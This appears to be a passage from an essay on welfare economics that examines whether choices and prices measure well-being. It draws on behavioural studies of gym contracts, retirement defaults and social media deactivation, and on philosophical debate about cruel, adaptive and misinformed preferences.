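She planned to go, and she stays at home.

The gym member contradicts her own plan, but the failing Pigou saw in our "telescopic faculty" is different. People who discount the future at a steady yearly rate, as in his example, never reverse a plan merely because time has passed, so their choices alone don't reveal an error. Pigou had to judge them by an outside standard, that equal satisfactions count equally whenever they come.

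A member who knows about her bias and one who doesn't should differ most in how fast they cancel. Writing a cancellation letter takes effort now and saves money later, so both will be tempted to put it off, but the naive member also believes each day that she will certainly write it tomorrow. In the model, a member who understands her bias and could save $1 a day by cancelling delays by less than 15 days on average, even if β is as low as 0.5. A naive member with a β of 0.7 delays by more than 60 days. The real members let 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, and a fifth of them took at least four months. Delays this long are hard to explain if members knowingly chose the contract as a way to commit themselves.

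The researchers considered other explanations, such as risk aversion, the nuisance of paying each time and the pleasure of feeling like a member, and none fits all the findings. Pressure from sales staff fits most of them, but a fee that a salesman talked someone into paying is still poor evidence of what the gym is worth to that person.

The study is strong evidence that the members made a mistake, because they paid more for the same visits and gained nothing obvious in return. But it isn't evidence that they would have been better off without the gym, since someone who overpays at $17 a visit may still get $30 worth of benefit from each one.

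### Defaults and the weather

American employers often offer a tax-favoured retirement plan called a 401(k). In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its plan unless they opted out, and compared them with employees hired earlier, who had to opt in. Both groups could choose any contribution and any fund, so the only change was what happened if an employee did nothing. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, participation among new hires more than doubled. A large share of the participants also kept both the employer's default contribution rate and its default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

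If the two groups were otherwise alike, many people in at least one of them did not have the savings they would have chosen on reflection. We can't tell from the comparison which group this was. The earlier employees may have wanted to save and never got round to it, or some of the later ones may have preferred the cash. This evidence of inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from behaviour, because the same kind of people "revealed" opposite preferences under two versions of a form. Madrian and Shea think that inertia explains part of the effect, and that the default also influenced some employees' beliefs because they took it as investment advice.

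The case for error is stronger where keeping the default means losing free money. Chicago Booth notes that many employees who kept it missed part of their employer's matching contribution. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved, up to 6 per cent of salary, and the default is 3 per cent. An employee on $40,000 who keeps the default saves $1,200 and receives $600. If she saved another $1,200, she would receive another $600, an immediate return of 50 per cent. Some people need the extra $1,200 too badly to wait for it, but most people who keep the default probably haven't weighed that need against the match.

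Buyers sometimes regret a purchase and return it. Using records of catalogue orders for cold-weather items, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* that an item is 3.95 per cent more likely to be returned if the day it was ordered was 30°F colder. They attribute this to projection bias, in which people know that their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so a buyer on a freezing morning expects to want a heavy coat all winter as much as she does now.

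The effect is small, and it includes only mistakes that buyers thought were worth the trouble of mailing back a parcel. By the time of the return, the buyer has tried on the coat, which seems a good reason to trust the return more than the order. This is a reply to the objection that the weather may influence the return just as it influenced the order, which would make the return only a second inconsistency.

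*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) covers more than 40 million vehicle sales and finds that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel-drives depend heavily on the weather at the time. None of the rational explanations considered in the paper fully accounts for this. Owners drive a car for several years in all kinds of weather, so the weather on the day they buy it should make almost no difference. Some buyers must have bought a car they would not have chosen on another day, though the sales records can't show whether they later regretted it.

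### Giving up Facebook

Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The median user wanted about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

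Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They also reported being happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being. After the four weeks, they still used Facebook less than the comparison group and put a lower value on it.

Users demanded $100 to give up Facebook and then felt slightly better without it. If well-being means how people feel, they were wrong to put a positive value on it. But people may use Facebook to stay informed, and they were right to expect to be less informed without it. The fall in valuations afterwards is stronger evidence of a mistake, because it suggests that experience corrected a belief, though four weeks away may instead have broken a habit and changed what people wanted. Allcott and colleagues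 conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. The estimates of what generative AI is worth to Americans rest on a similar question, and the respondents had not tried a month without AI before they answered.

A much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), which covers the political results, reports samples of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and others, 2025) compares people who deactivated for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the middle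 of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. This improvement is tiny, but the index should have got worse if Facebook made people feel better by anything like as much as the payment they ask for giving it up implies.

Neither experiment shows that users were making a mistake when they logged on. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song came closer in *Digital Addiction* (2022), which reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The economists paid some participants to use social media less for a while, and the reduction outlasted the payments, which suggests a habit. They gave others an app for setting optional limits on their own future screen time, and these participants cut their use by about 16 per cent. The economists estimate from their model that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

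People who set such limits evidently expect to use their phones more than they want to. Their choice to set a limit on Sunday conflicts with their choice to scroll on Monday, and calling the scrolling the error favors Sunday's choice. The best reason to favor it is that participants also underestimated their future phone use, which is a factual mistake.

A user can also be right to stay on a platform that she wishes did not exist. For a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

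The students in this experiment need not be mistaken. Each uses TikTok because the others do, and being the only one without it is worse than being on it. The usual calculation of consumer surplus takes everyone else's use as given, so it shows a benefit of $59 per person from a product that the average student would pay to abolish. The error comes from inferring the total benefit from individual choices. The survey on generative AI also took other people's use as given, so some of the value it found may reflect the disadvantage of going without AI while colleagues and classmates use it.

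### How often people choose against their own happiness

Social scientists look for mistakes where they expect to find them, so a list of such studies makes mistakes look more common than they are. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied a broader set of decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Each respondent considered one or more imaginary decisions. One was a choice between a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

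The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The students' answers show how much this depends on the decision. (The figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

| Decision | Same option for both | Happier with one, would choose the other | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% happier with the apple, choose the orange | 2% |
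| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% happier going home, save the money | 5% |
| More sleep or higher pay | 75% | 23% happier with more sleep, take the pay | 1% |
| Selective college or sociable one | 75% | 22% happier at the sociable one, choose the selective one | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% happier following the passion, choose the career | 3% |

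People choose the piece of fruit they expect to enjoy. In the decisions that matter most, they much more often choose against their own predictions of what would make them happier, usually in the same direction. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, respondents favoured money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. Economists often infer the value of things like sleep from the pay people accept for going without them. If people generally choose as these respondents did, that pay understates the happiness they expect to lose.

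The 83 per cent figure also depends on the trade-offs respondents were offered. Some respondents chose between a high income and a lasting legacy at three different levels of income. At any one level, about 12 per cent chose against their predicted happiness. But among those who answered consistently, ranking the income option higher as the income rose, 22 per cent chose against their predicted happiness at one or more levels. Many more people would probably give up some happiness for something else if they were offered enough of it.

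Students who chose against their predicted happiness rarely thought they had made a mistake. At the end of the survey, 7 per cent said that any such choices were a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Besides their own happiness, students cared most about a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Across all the decisions, expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in students' choices, and adding eleven other considerations, including these, raised that only to 41 per cent. For the career decision, the same addition raised it from 24 to 37 per cent.

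Some of the gap between choice and happiness may come from the survey itself. The gap averaged 7.4 percentage points when Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one of the two questions, and 10.8 when they asked the same people both. The decisions were also hypothetical, so people could say they would take the job with more sleep without having to act on it.

More important for Hawtrey's objection, the survey compares choices with predictions of happiness. The 83 per cent agreement is therefore good evidence that people mostly aim at happiness, but almost no evidence that they correctly judge what will bring it. The gym members would also have shown high agreement, because someone who expects to exercise nine times a month will say that membership would make her happier, and will choose it.

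### Whether buyers learn

A natural reply is that mistakes are temporary. A person who overpays for a gym finds out within months, and sellers who disappoint their customers lose business.

The gym records partly support this. People on unsubsidised annual contracts went 4.4 times a month in the first year. Those who stayed for a second year went 6.0 times a month, because many infrequent visitors had left, and the cost per visit fell from about $15 to $11. On the monthly contract, however, members who remained in the second half of the year went less often than the starting group had, and the cost per visit rose from $17 to almost $23. People who started on the monthly contract had paid more for the freedom to leave at any time, but after a year they were 17 per cent more likely to still be members than people who started on the annual one.

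Annual and monthly members used the same clubs and had the same chance to notice how seldom they went. The main difference is that an annual contract ends unless the member renews it, while a monthly one continues until the member cancels. People apparently learn from experience, but they may not act on it until something forces a decision.

Better information would not have been enough either. One health insurer gave its members a list that showed both a discounted contract and a price of $6 a visit. The 1,566 members who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit in the first six months.

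Buyers also can't count on sellers to correct their mistakes. In earlier theoretical work, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that when customers are overconfident about their self-control, the most profitable contract renews automatically and charges less per visit than the visit costs the club. Of the 97 clubs they surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. Clubs can adopt such a contract without intending to exploit anyone, because those that try it will see that it is profitable.

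Learning should work best for cheap things that people buy often. It is unlikely to help much with decisions people rarely repeat, such as choosing a first career, and it was on decisions like these that the Cornell students departed furthest from the option they predicted would make them happier.

### Whether anyone else would choose better

Another reply is that officials and employers make mistakes too. Madrian and Shea, quoted by Econlib, report simulations of retirement plans in which automatic enrolment leads, after only a few years, to lower total savings than requiring an active decision. Employees who would have chosen a higher contribution stay at the default. A poor default affects more people than one individual's bad choice because it applies to everyone who does nothing.

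This is a strong argument against letting officials choose for people, but a much weaker defense of prices as a measure of welfare, because prices can be inaccurate even if officials' judgments are worse. There are also alternatives to trusting every purchase or overruling it. Some economists try to work out what buyers would choose with better information.

### Ends other than happiness

A third defence is that people often have good reasons to choose something other than their own happiness. Benjamin and his colleagues later tested this on a high-stakes decision. New American doctors rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a national system matches them to places. The researchers asked students from 23 medical schools how happy they expected to be at each of their top choices. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the rankings agreed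 with expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Some students preferred a more prestigious hospital, or a place where their husband or wife wanted to live. They had prepared for this decision for years, and Benjamin concludes that they gave up happiness on purpose.

This seems right, and it means that we can't count every choice that fails to maximise happiness as a mistake. Kahneman came to a similar view. In a 2018 interview that UCLA Anderson Review quotes, he said he had left happiness research because people don't try to maximise happiness, but want "to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives".

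But this defence creates two problems. If a student picks a hospital for her husband's sake, her choice may be evidence of what is good for her on a desire theory, since she gets what she wanted, but on a hedonist theory it is evidence that she accepted a loss, as Sen's commitment would be. The second problem is practical. Suppose a father would pay up to £300 for his daughter's swimming lessons, purely because of the good they will do her. An economist who counts his £300 as a benefit to him and then adds the benefit to her has counted the same good twice.

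Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offer a more radical defence in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics was never a theory of happiness, and that when an economist calls one option better for a person than another, this means only that the person would choose it. Evidence about feelings can't refute such a claim, because the claim isn't about feelings. Problems of self-control don't refute it either. In Gul and Pesendorfer's models, a person who sets a limit on her phone use prefers a shorter list of options to a longer one, and that preference shows up in her choices like any other.

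This is hard to fault as an account of what economists need to predict behaviour. It also protects the inference from choice to preference, but only by giving up the later steps from preference to welfare. On this definition, the gym members were better off with the contract they chose because they chose it, and the $614 they lost doesn't count against that. Anyone who uses consumer surplus to decide whether a policy benefits people, or clicks to decide whether an AI system helps them, is making a further claim about welfare that Gul and Pesendorfer declined to make.

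## Second objection: some satisfactions are bad

Hawtrey's second objection would stand even if no buyer ever made a mistake. Suppose a manager humiliates a trainee in front of ten colleagues. Each colleague enjoys it as much as he expected to and gains 1 unit of satisfaction, while the trainee loses 8. The plain sum is

(10 × 1) − 8 = +2

By that measure, the humiliation did some good, and a bigger audience makes it look better still. If 100,000 strangers watch a video of the scene and gain a thousandth of a unit each, they add another 100 units. Enough viewers will outweigh any amount of suffering by the victim.

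Prices don't show whether a satisfaction is bad, because a ticket to watch someone being humiliated looks like any other ticket in the sales records. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games in which people even pay to make someone else worse off. In an experiment that the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported in 2001, players could give up some of their own money to "burn" other players' money, and most did.

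Critics of the plain sum also object to gains at other people's expense, trivial or debasing pleasures, happiness that rests on an illusion, and contentment with too little. Some of these are bad for the person who has them, some are bad for other people, and a few may be bad in themselves.

### Enjoying another person's pain

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought that no pleasure is bad in itself. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that even the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain, "this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". He thought it was bad only because of its consequences. He would therefore have called the sum of +2 incomplete, because other trainees will hear about the scene and dread their own turn. If ten of them lose half a unit each, the total falls to −3. Such effects are common, so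 most real cruelty is wrong by Bentham's method, but only when the suffering it causes outweighs the pleasure.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that adds up how far people get what they prefer but excludes antisocial preferences, among which he listed sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Under his rule, the ten onlookers' pleasure adds nothing to the sum, so the total is −8.

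Harsanyi took the basis of morality to be a general goodwill towards other people. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality shouldn't count when we decide what is good for society. Harsanyi can say this without denying that the pleasure is good for the sadist.

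This is a convincing reason not to arrange humiliations for people who enjoy them, but a weaker reason to treat the enjoyment as worthless once it has happened. A person of goodwill might still be glad that the onlookers enjoyed themselves. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general criterion for which satisfactions to count. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed counting only "legitimate" interests but never clearly defined them, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

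The lack of a criterion matters most for resentment. A woman who learns that a colleague earns more for the same work may want his pay cut if she can't have a rise. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, many of the players who burned other players' money seemed to care whether those players deserved the money. An economist who discards every such preference will also discard some fair complaints.

G. E. Moore, whose ethics Hawtrey followed, thought cruel pleasures have negative value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Pleasure may have some small value by itself, but enjoying another's pain is, as a whole, a great evil. The onlookers' enjoyment therefore makes things worse. If each onlooker's enjoyment counts as, say, −0.5, the total is −13.

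J. J. C. Smart's *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961) describes a case on which all three views disagree. A universe has a single inhabitant, who wrongly believes that other beings exist and are in agony, and who delights in the thought. The delight harms nobody. Smart judged this universe better than an empty one because its inhabitant is happy. Harsanyi's rule gives the delight no weight, so the universe is no better than an empty one, and on Moore's view it is worse.

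Smart expected readers to recoil. He suggested this was because real sadists nearly always cause harm, and people have come to hate the state of mind along with its effects. That may well be true, but a similar explanation could be given for why people think pleasure is good, since pleasant things are often useful to us, and Smart did not doubt the value of pleasure for that reason.

### Whether Pigou and Hawtrey differed only in words

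Pigou replied to Hawtrey that discounting a cruel pleasure gives the same result as subtracting the damage it does to character. The humiliation example shows when the two methods agree.

Suppose Hawtrey would value each onlooker's pleasure at 0, which makes his total −8. Pigou counts each pleasure as 1 and subtracts d for the damage to that onlooker's character. If d is the same for everyone, his total is

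10 × (1 − d) − 8

The two totals match if d is 1. But if five of the onlookers watch scenes like this every week and have no kindness left to lose, d is 0 for them, so Pigou's total rises to −3 while Hawtrey's stays at −8. Pigou's method gives the most weight to the enjoyment of the cruellest onlookers, because watching one more humiliation can't make them any worse.

Smart's lone sadist is the extreme case. If he dies a minute after his happy thought, the thought has no time to affect his character, so Pigou has to count it as a pure gain, while Hawtrey does not. Their views therefore differ, even if the difference seldom shows in practice.

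Pigou had a better answer in his early work on ethics. In an essay that Aldrich describes, he suggested that the more virtue there is in a state of mind, the more a given amount of happiness adds to its goodness. The simplest such function multiplies the two. When virtue is 2, an extra unit of happiness adds 2, and when virtue is 0 it adds nothing. If virtue can be negative, as it might be in someone who is gloating, extra happiness makes the state of mind worse. This lowers the value of a cruel pleasure while the person feels it, whatever its after-effects. It would have brought Pigou close to Hawtrey, but his 1929 reply relied only on the after-effects.

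By 1951, Pigou had changed his position. He acknowledged a general feeling that some satisfactions are "in their nature better than others", even when no dissatisfaction follows. But he defined "welfare" as satisfactions, not goodness, and accepted that a government might sometimes have to prefer less welfare and more goodness. He could therefore have said that the humiliation raises welfare by 2 and that the government ought to prevent it anyway.

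That position is consistent, but it requires giving up his 1912 claim that welfare means the same thing as good. Cruelty also undermines his presumption that a gain in economic welfare is probably a gain overall, because nearly all the unmeasured effects of a market for cruelty are harmful.

### Preferences about how other people fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and external if it is for other people to have or lack one. He objected to counting external preferences at all, including kind ones.

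In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. To put numbers on it, suppose 40 residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 never swim but admire people who do. If the admirers' preferences count, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers' interests twice, once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'.

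H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice, because there are 110 people with one preference each, and leaving out the admirers would mean that 20 of them don't count at all. Hart seems right about votes, but Dworkin's other argument is better. If external preferences count, how much a person gets depends on how much other people like or respect him. Dworkin imagined racists who are not ill themselves but want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. A sum that includes their preferences does not treat the two patients as equals.

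The same thing happens when the external preferences are kind. Suppose rescuers can reach only one of two trapped miners. The first would gain 8 from rescue and the second 9, but the first also has ten admirers who would each gain 1 from knowing he was safe. Rescuing the first miner produces the larger total, 18 to 9, but if the admirers' gains are left out, rescuing the second does, 9 to 8. Harsanyi's earlier rule would still count the admirers' gains, because they wish nobody harm. But ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he wrote that all external preferences should be left out of the social total.

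This seems too strict if the popular miner's parents are among the admirers, since they will suffer badly if he dies. In 1999 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed ignoring only "non-affective" concern for others, meaning concern that goes beyond any effect on how the person feels. The parents' grief would then count, because they feel it. But the ten onlookers' enjoyment would count for the same reason, which would bring the humiliation back to +2. To count the grief but not the gloating, an economist has to consider what each feeling is about, as Harsanyi did in 1982.

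### Gains at someone else's expense

Some satisfactions require other people to have less. Two neighbours may each want the smartest car on the street. If one buys it, he is proud and the other is envious. If both buy equally smart cars, neither gets the distinction he paid for, though the sales records show two willing buyers.

This kind of satisfaction is bad for other people but not bad in itself. A runner can enjoy winning without wanting her rivals to be miserable. Her satisfaction would be bad in itself if she were as willing to pay to put a stone in a rival's shoe as to pay for better training.

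Harsanyi's exclusion of envy can mislead here. If an economist counts the first neighbour's pride as +1 and excludes the second's envy of −1, the car appears to increase total satisfaction by 1. Counting both feelings gives 0, and so does excluding both. The error comes from treating the loser's envy in a contest for status as antisocial but the winner's pride as respectable.

A bicycle thief is different again, because the objection is to how he got the bicycle. He usually has nothing against its owner and would be just as happy to find an abandoned one, so his preference isn't antisocial in Harsanyi's sense. His pleasure in cycling is also innocent.

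Gary Becker's economic theory of crime (1968) weighed the offender's gain against the victim's loss. George Stigler objected two years later that society has branded such gains as illicit, so there is no reason to give them a positive value. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae took up the dispute in *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986). They borrowed the legal term "standing" to mean a person's right to have their gains and losses counted, and one of their hard cases was whether a thief has it.

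Whether the thief has standing can decide a policy. Say the owner values the bicycle at £300, the thief gets £100 worth of use from it, and a police scheme costs £250 for each theft it prevents. If the thief has standing, a theft costs society £200 and the scheme isn't worth funding, but if he doesn't, the theft costs £300 and the scheme is worth funding. If he has standing and values the bicycle at £400, the theft passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, since he could compensate the owner and still be better off. Someone who gives thieves standing can still oppose theft because owners spend money on locks and thieves spend their days stealing instead of doing something useful, but the case against theft then again depends on its side effects.

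Richard Zerbe, another economist, argued in 1991 that legal rights should largely settle who has standing. This resolves the bicycle case, since the thief has no right to the bicycle, but it makes the analysis only as good as the law. In the American South before the Civil War, the law treated an escaped slave as lost property. An analyst who followed it would have counted the owner's loss and left out the value of freedom to the slave.

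### Trivial and debasing pleasures

Bentham wrote that, prejudice aside, the game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. John Stuart Mill disagreed, arguing in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if almost everyone who knows both well clearly prefers it, and not because they feel a duty to. By this test he judged it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because Socrates knows both sides of the comparison.

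Plenty of people know poetry and still spend the evening on something like push-pin. Mill answered that the capacity for nobler feelings is delicate and dies without use, so many who choose the lower pleasure can no longer enjoy the higher one. No doubt this happens, but his answer lets him dismiss anyone who disagrees with him. Moore raised a more basic objection. If pleasure is the only good, one pleasure can be better than another only by being greater in quantity, so if quality also matters, pleasure is not the only good.

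Mill's test is compatible with what people buy. His judges compare whole kinds of pleasure, and might refuse to give up all reading for any quantity of crisps. Prices reflect choices between one more novel and one more packet of crisps. Someone can consistently refuse to give up reading and still buy crisps instead of a novel tonight, so sales figures neither support nor refute Mill's ranking.

Two economists of the period hoped to judge consumption by some standard other than price. Hobson, in *Work and Wealth* (1914), held that equal amounts of income can yield very different amounts of human welfare, and complained that economists lose track of products once they are sold. Hawtrey divided goods into "utility products", which keep people alive or spare them pain and discomfort, and "plus products", which give positive enjoyment. According to Hirai's *HES, Colorado, 2009 Hawtrey* (2013),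 Hawtrey thought any contribution the economy could make to true ends would come from plus products, especially through aesthetic and intellectual pleasure.

Liberals ask who is entitled to judge which satisfactions are bad. Hawtrey relied on leaders to examine the ends that people pursue, and on education to give everyone the sense of values appropriate to a governing class. Hobson admitted that no standard of welfare could be as stable or as widely accepted as money. But he thought that every statesman and reformer already uses some rough idea of the general welfare, and that their ideas largely agree.

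Harsanyi gave the liberal reply in 1992. In his example, Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might reasonably say that Peter has misjudged his own abilities or his chances of a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, and Peter has no wish to choose on that basis, Harsanyi found it hard even to imagine the logical structure of an argument that would show Peter was wrong. A little surprisingly, he writes a few pages later that the scholarly values of Socrates are presumably "intrinsically much superior" to those of the fool.

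Judging a pleasure to be poor is also different from forbidding it. Harsanyi thought he had no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, and no right to forcibly stop him from drinking.

The liberal worry is serious for push-pin and poetry, where critics can usually show at most that the person is missing something better. It is a much weaker objection to excluding cruelty. Robert Goodin explained why in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), his term for filtering out some preferences before adding up the rest. If we respect people's preferences because we respect people, that respect is also a reason not to count preferences for degrading them. We can exclude the onlookers' enjoyment if we know what they are enjoying, without ranking their whole way of life. AI developers face a similar choice about which preferences to exclude when a user asks for help in hurting someone.

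### Happiness that rests on an illusion

Suppose the ten colleagues mock the trainee in a group chat that he never sees. He thinks they like him and is happy at work. If only feelings count, he has lost nothing, and their fun is a gain of 10.

Most people would say that something has gone badly for a trainee who wrongly believes his colleagues respect him. Harsanyi's explanation is that people want actual success, love and respect, not merely the belief that they have them, even if the two would feel exactly the same. He added that anyone who relies on false beliefs will make important decisions badly. This second reason doesn't apply if the trainee never has to act on his mistake, but the first still does, because he wanted his colleagues' respect and didn't get it.

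Harsanyi held that the worth of such happiness depends on the person's informed preferences, meaning what he would prefer if he knew the relevant facts. Harsanyi expected most people to give it less weight than happiness based on the truth, though not always. A dying woman, for example, might prefer not to hear that her son has lost his job. The trainee's happiness is worth less to him than it seems, but it harms nobody else and is not bad in itself, as cruelty may be. A hedonist would deny that it is worth less than it seems.

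### Contentment with too little

People get used to what they have. In his 1951 article, Pigou imagined two students of similar temperament on the same tour of Europe, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. He saw no reason to suppose that the rich one has a better time once both are used to their way of travelling. He concluded that above "a certain moderate level" of income, further increases may do little for economic welfare in the long run. The economist Georges-Henri Bousquet had earlier made the stronger claim that needs always grow until they catch up with income. Aldrich reports that Pigou saw some truth in this, but answered that while so many people were poor, "the goal of economic betterment is not a mere illusion".

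Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox comes to want only what he can get, through a process he neither chose nor noticed, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want less. Among the poor, the same process can hide serious deprivation. If people no longer want what they lack, giving it to them satisfies no preference of theirs. A government could then raise the share of satisfied preferences by lowering people's hopes, which usually costs less than fulfilling them.

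Amartya Sen argued that people with no prospect of anything better learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction understates their hardship. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows are unlikely to have been that much healthier.

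Martha Nussbaum describes two women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where men were paid more and only men could move up to better work. She did not complain. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and seems to have thought of the violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

The contentment in such cases isn't bad. A prisoner is better off for enjoying his hour in the sun, and nobody else is worse off for it. The mistake is to treat his enjoyment as evidence that prison suits him. A strict hedonist can't give this explanation, since on that theory a person who feels content is doing well. The hedonist can say only that Jayamma would feel better with higher pay, which may be false once she is used to the higher pay.

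Critics find the idea of adaptive preferences condescending. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected in 2002 to portraying women in other cultures as dupes of tradition. Women who veil may dislike parts of the practice and still judge that it brings them respect and security they couldn't get otherwise. H. E. Baber argued in 2007 that many of the standard examples involve no change in preference. A woman who puts up with low pay may want higher pay as much as anyone does, but keep quiet because she could lose her job for complaining.

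This seems right at least about Vasanti, who left her husband when her brothers gave her somewhere to go. It also suggests that the offer of a better job would test whether Jayamma has only resigned herself to carrying bricks. If she has, she will take the job immediately, but if her preferences have really adapted, she may turn it down. Her silence before any such offer is consistent with both explanations.

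## Correcting preferences, and asking people how satisfied they are

A job offer might test Jayamma's preferences, but economists can't make a real offer to everyone whose preferences they doubt. Instead, they have tried to correct the evidence, with help from philosophers. Some work out what people would want if they knew more. Others discard unreliable choices, or put a price on the harm that buyers overlook. The British government sometimes sets choices aside and asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. These methods mostly address Hawtrey's first objection, that buyers misjudge what will serve them, and do little about his second, that some satisfactions are bad.

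### What a better-informed person would want

In Harsanyi's 1982 account of informed preferences, people's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. On this account, the diner with the nut allergy has an informed preference for the fruit salad, whatever she orders.

The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for finding such preferences in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and sees which desires remain. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child would dwell on how rarely dogs bite. If the aversion fades, it was irrational by Brandt's test.

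In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so in Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, the actual Lonnie may need a guidebook that a fully informed Lonnie would have no use for.

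David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and for some pairs of lives, nobody can know both. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is never having known anything else, so someone who remembers life in the city can't fully know what that is like. Sobel also feared that even if someone could be fully informed, she might see her actual, limited self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that so much information would change a person's character, which makes it unclear why the actual person should accept the informed one's preferences as her own.

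These objections are strong against full information as a definition of welfare, but they matter much less for practical corrections. Lonnie needs only one fact, and learning it won't make him a different person. The same is true of a gym member who learns how rarely she will go and can then choose the cheaper pass.

Economists can also study people who already have the relevant information. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015) that pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over the shop's own brand 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. The active ingredient is the same, so many shoppers would probably buy the shop's own brand if they knew what pharmacists know. This assumes that pharmacists otherwise want what other shoppers want, which is reasonable for aspirin but less so for a choice of career.

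More information would not change the preferences of the ten colleagues who enjoy a trainee's humiliation, because they already know what they are watching. This is why Harsanyi needed a separate rule to exclude antisocial preferences.

### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that starts from actual choices. An economist records what a person chooses from different menus and in different circumstances, such as with a different default option or at another time of day. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

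Suppose a man makes these choices at a canteen:

| On the menu | He chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Soup |
| Salad, pie | Salad |
| Soup, pie | Pie |
| Soup, salad, pie | Soup |

Soup ranks above salad because the diner never picks salad when he could have soup, and salad ranks above pie for the same reason. But soup and pie have no ranking, since he picks pie when those are the only two options and soup when all three are available. We can't infer from the first two rankings that soup ranks above pie, because that would overrule his choice of pie over soup.

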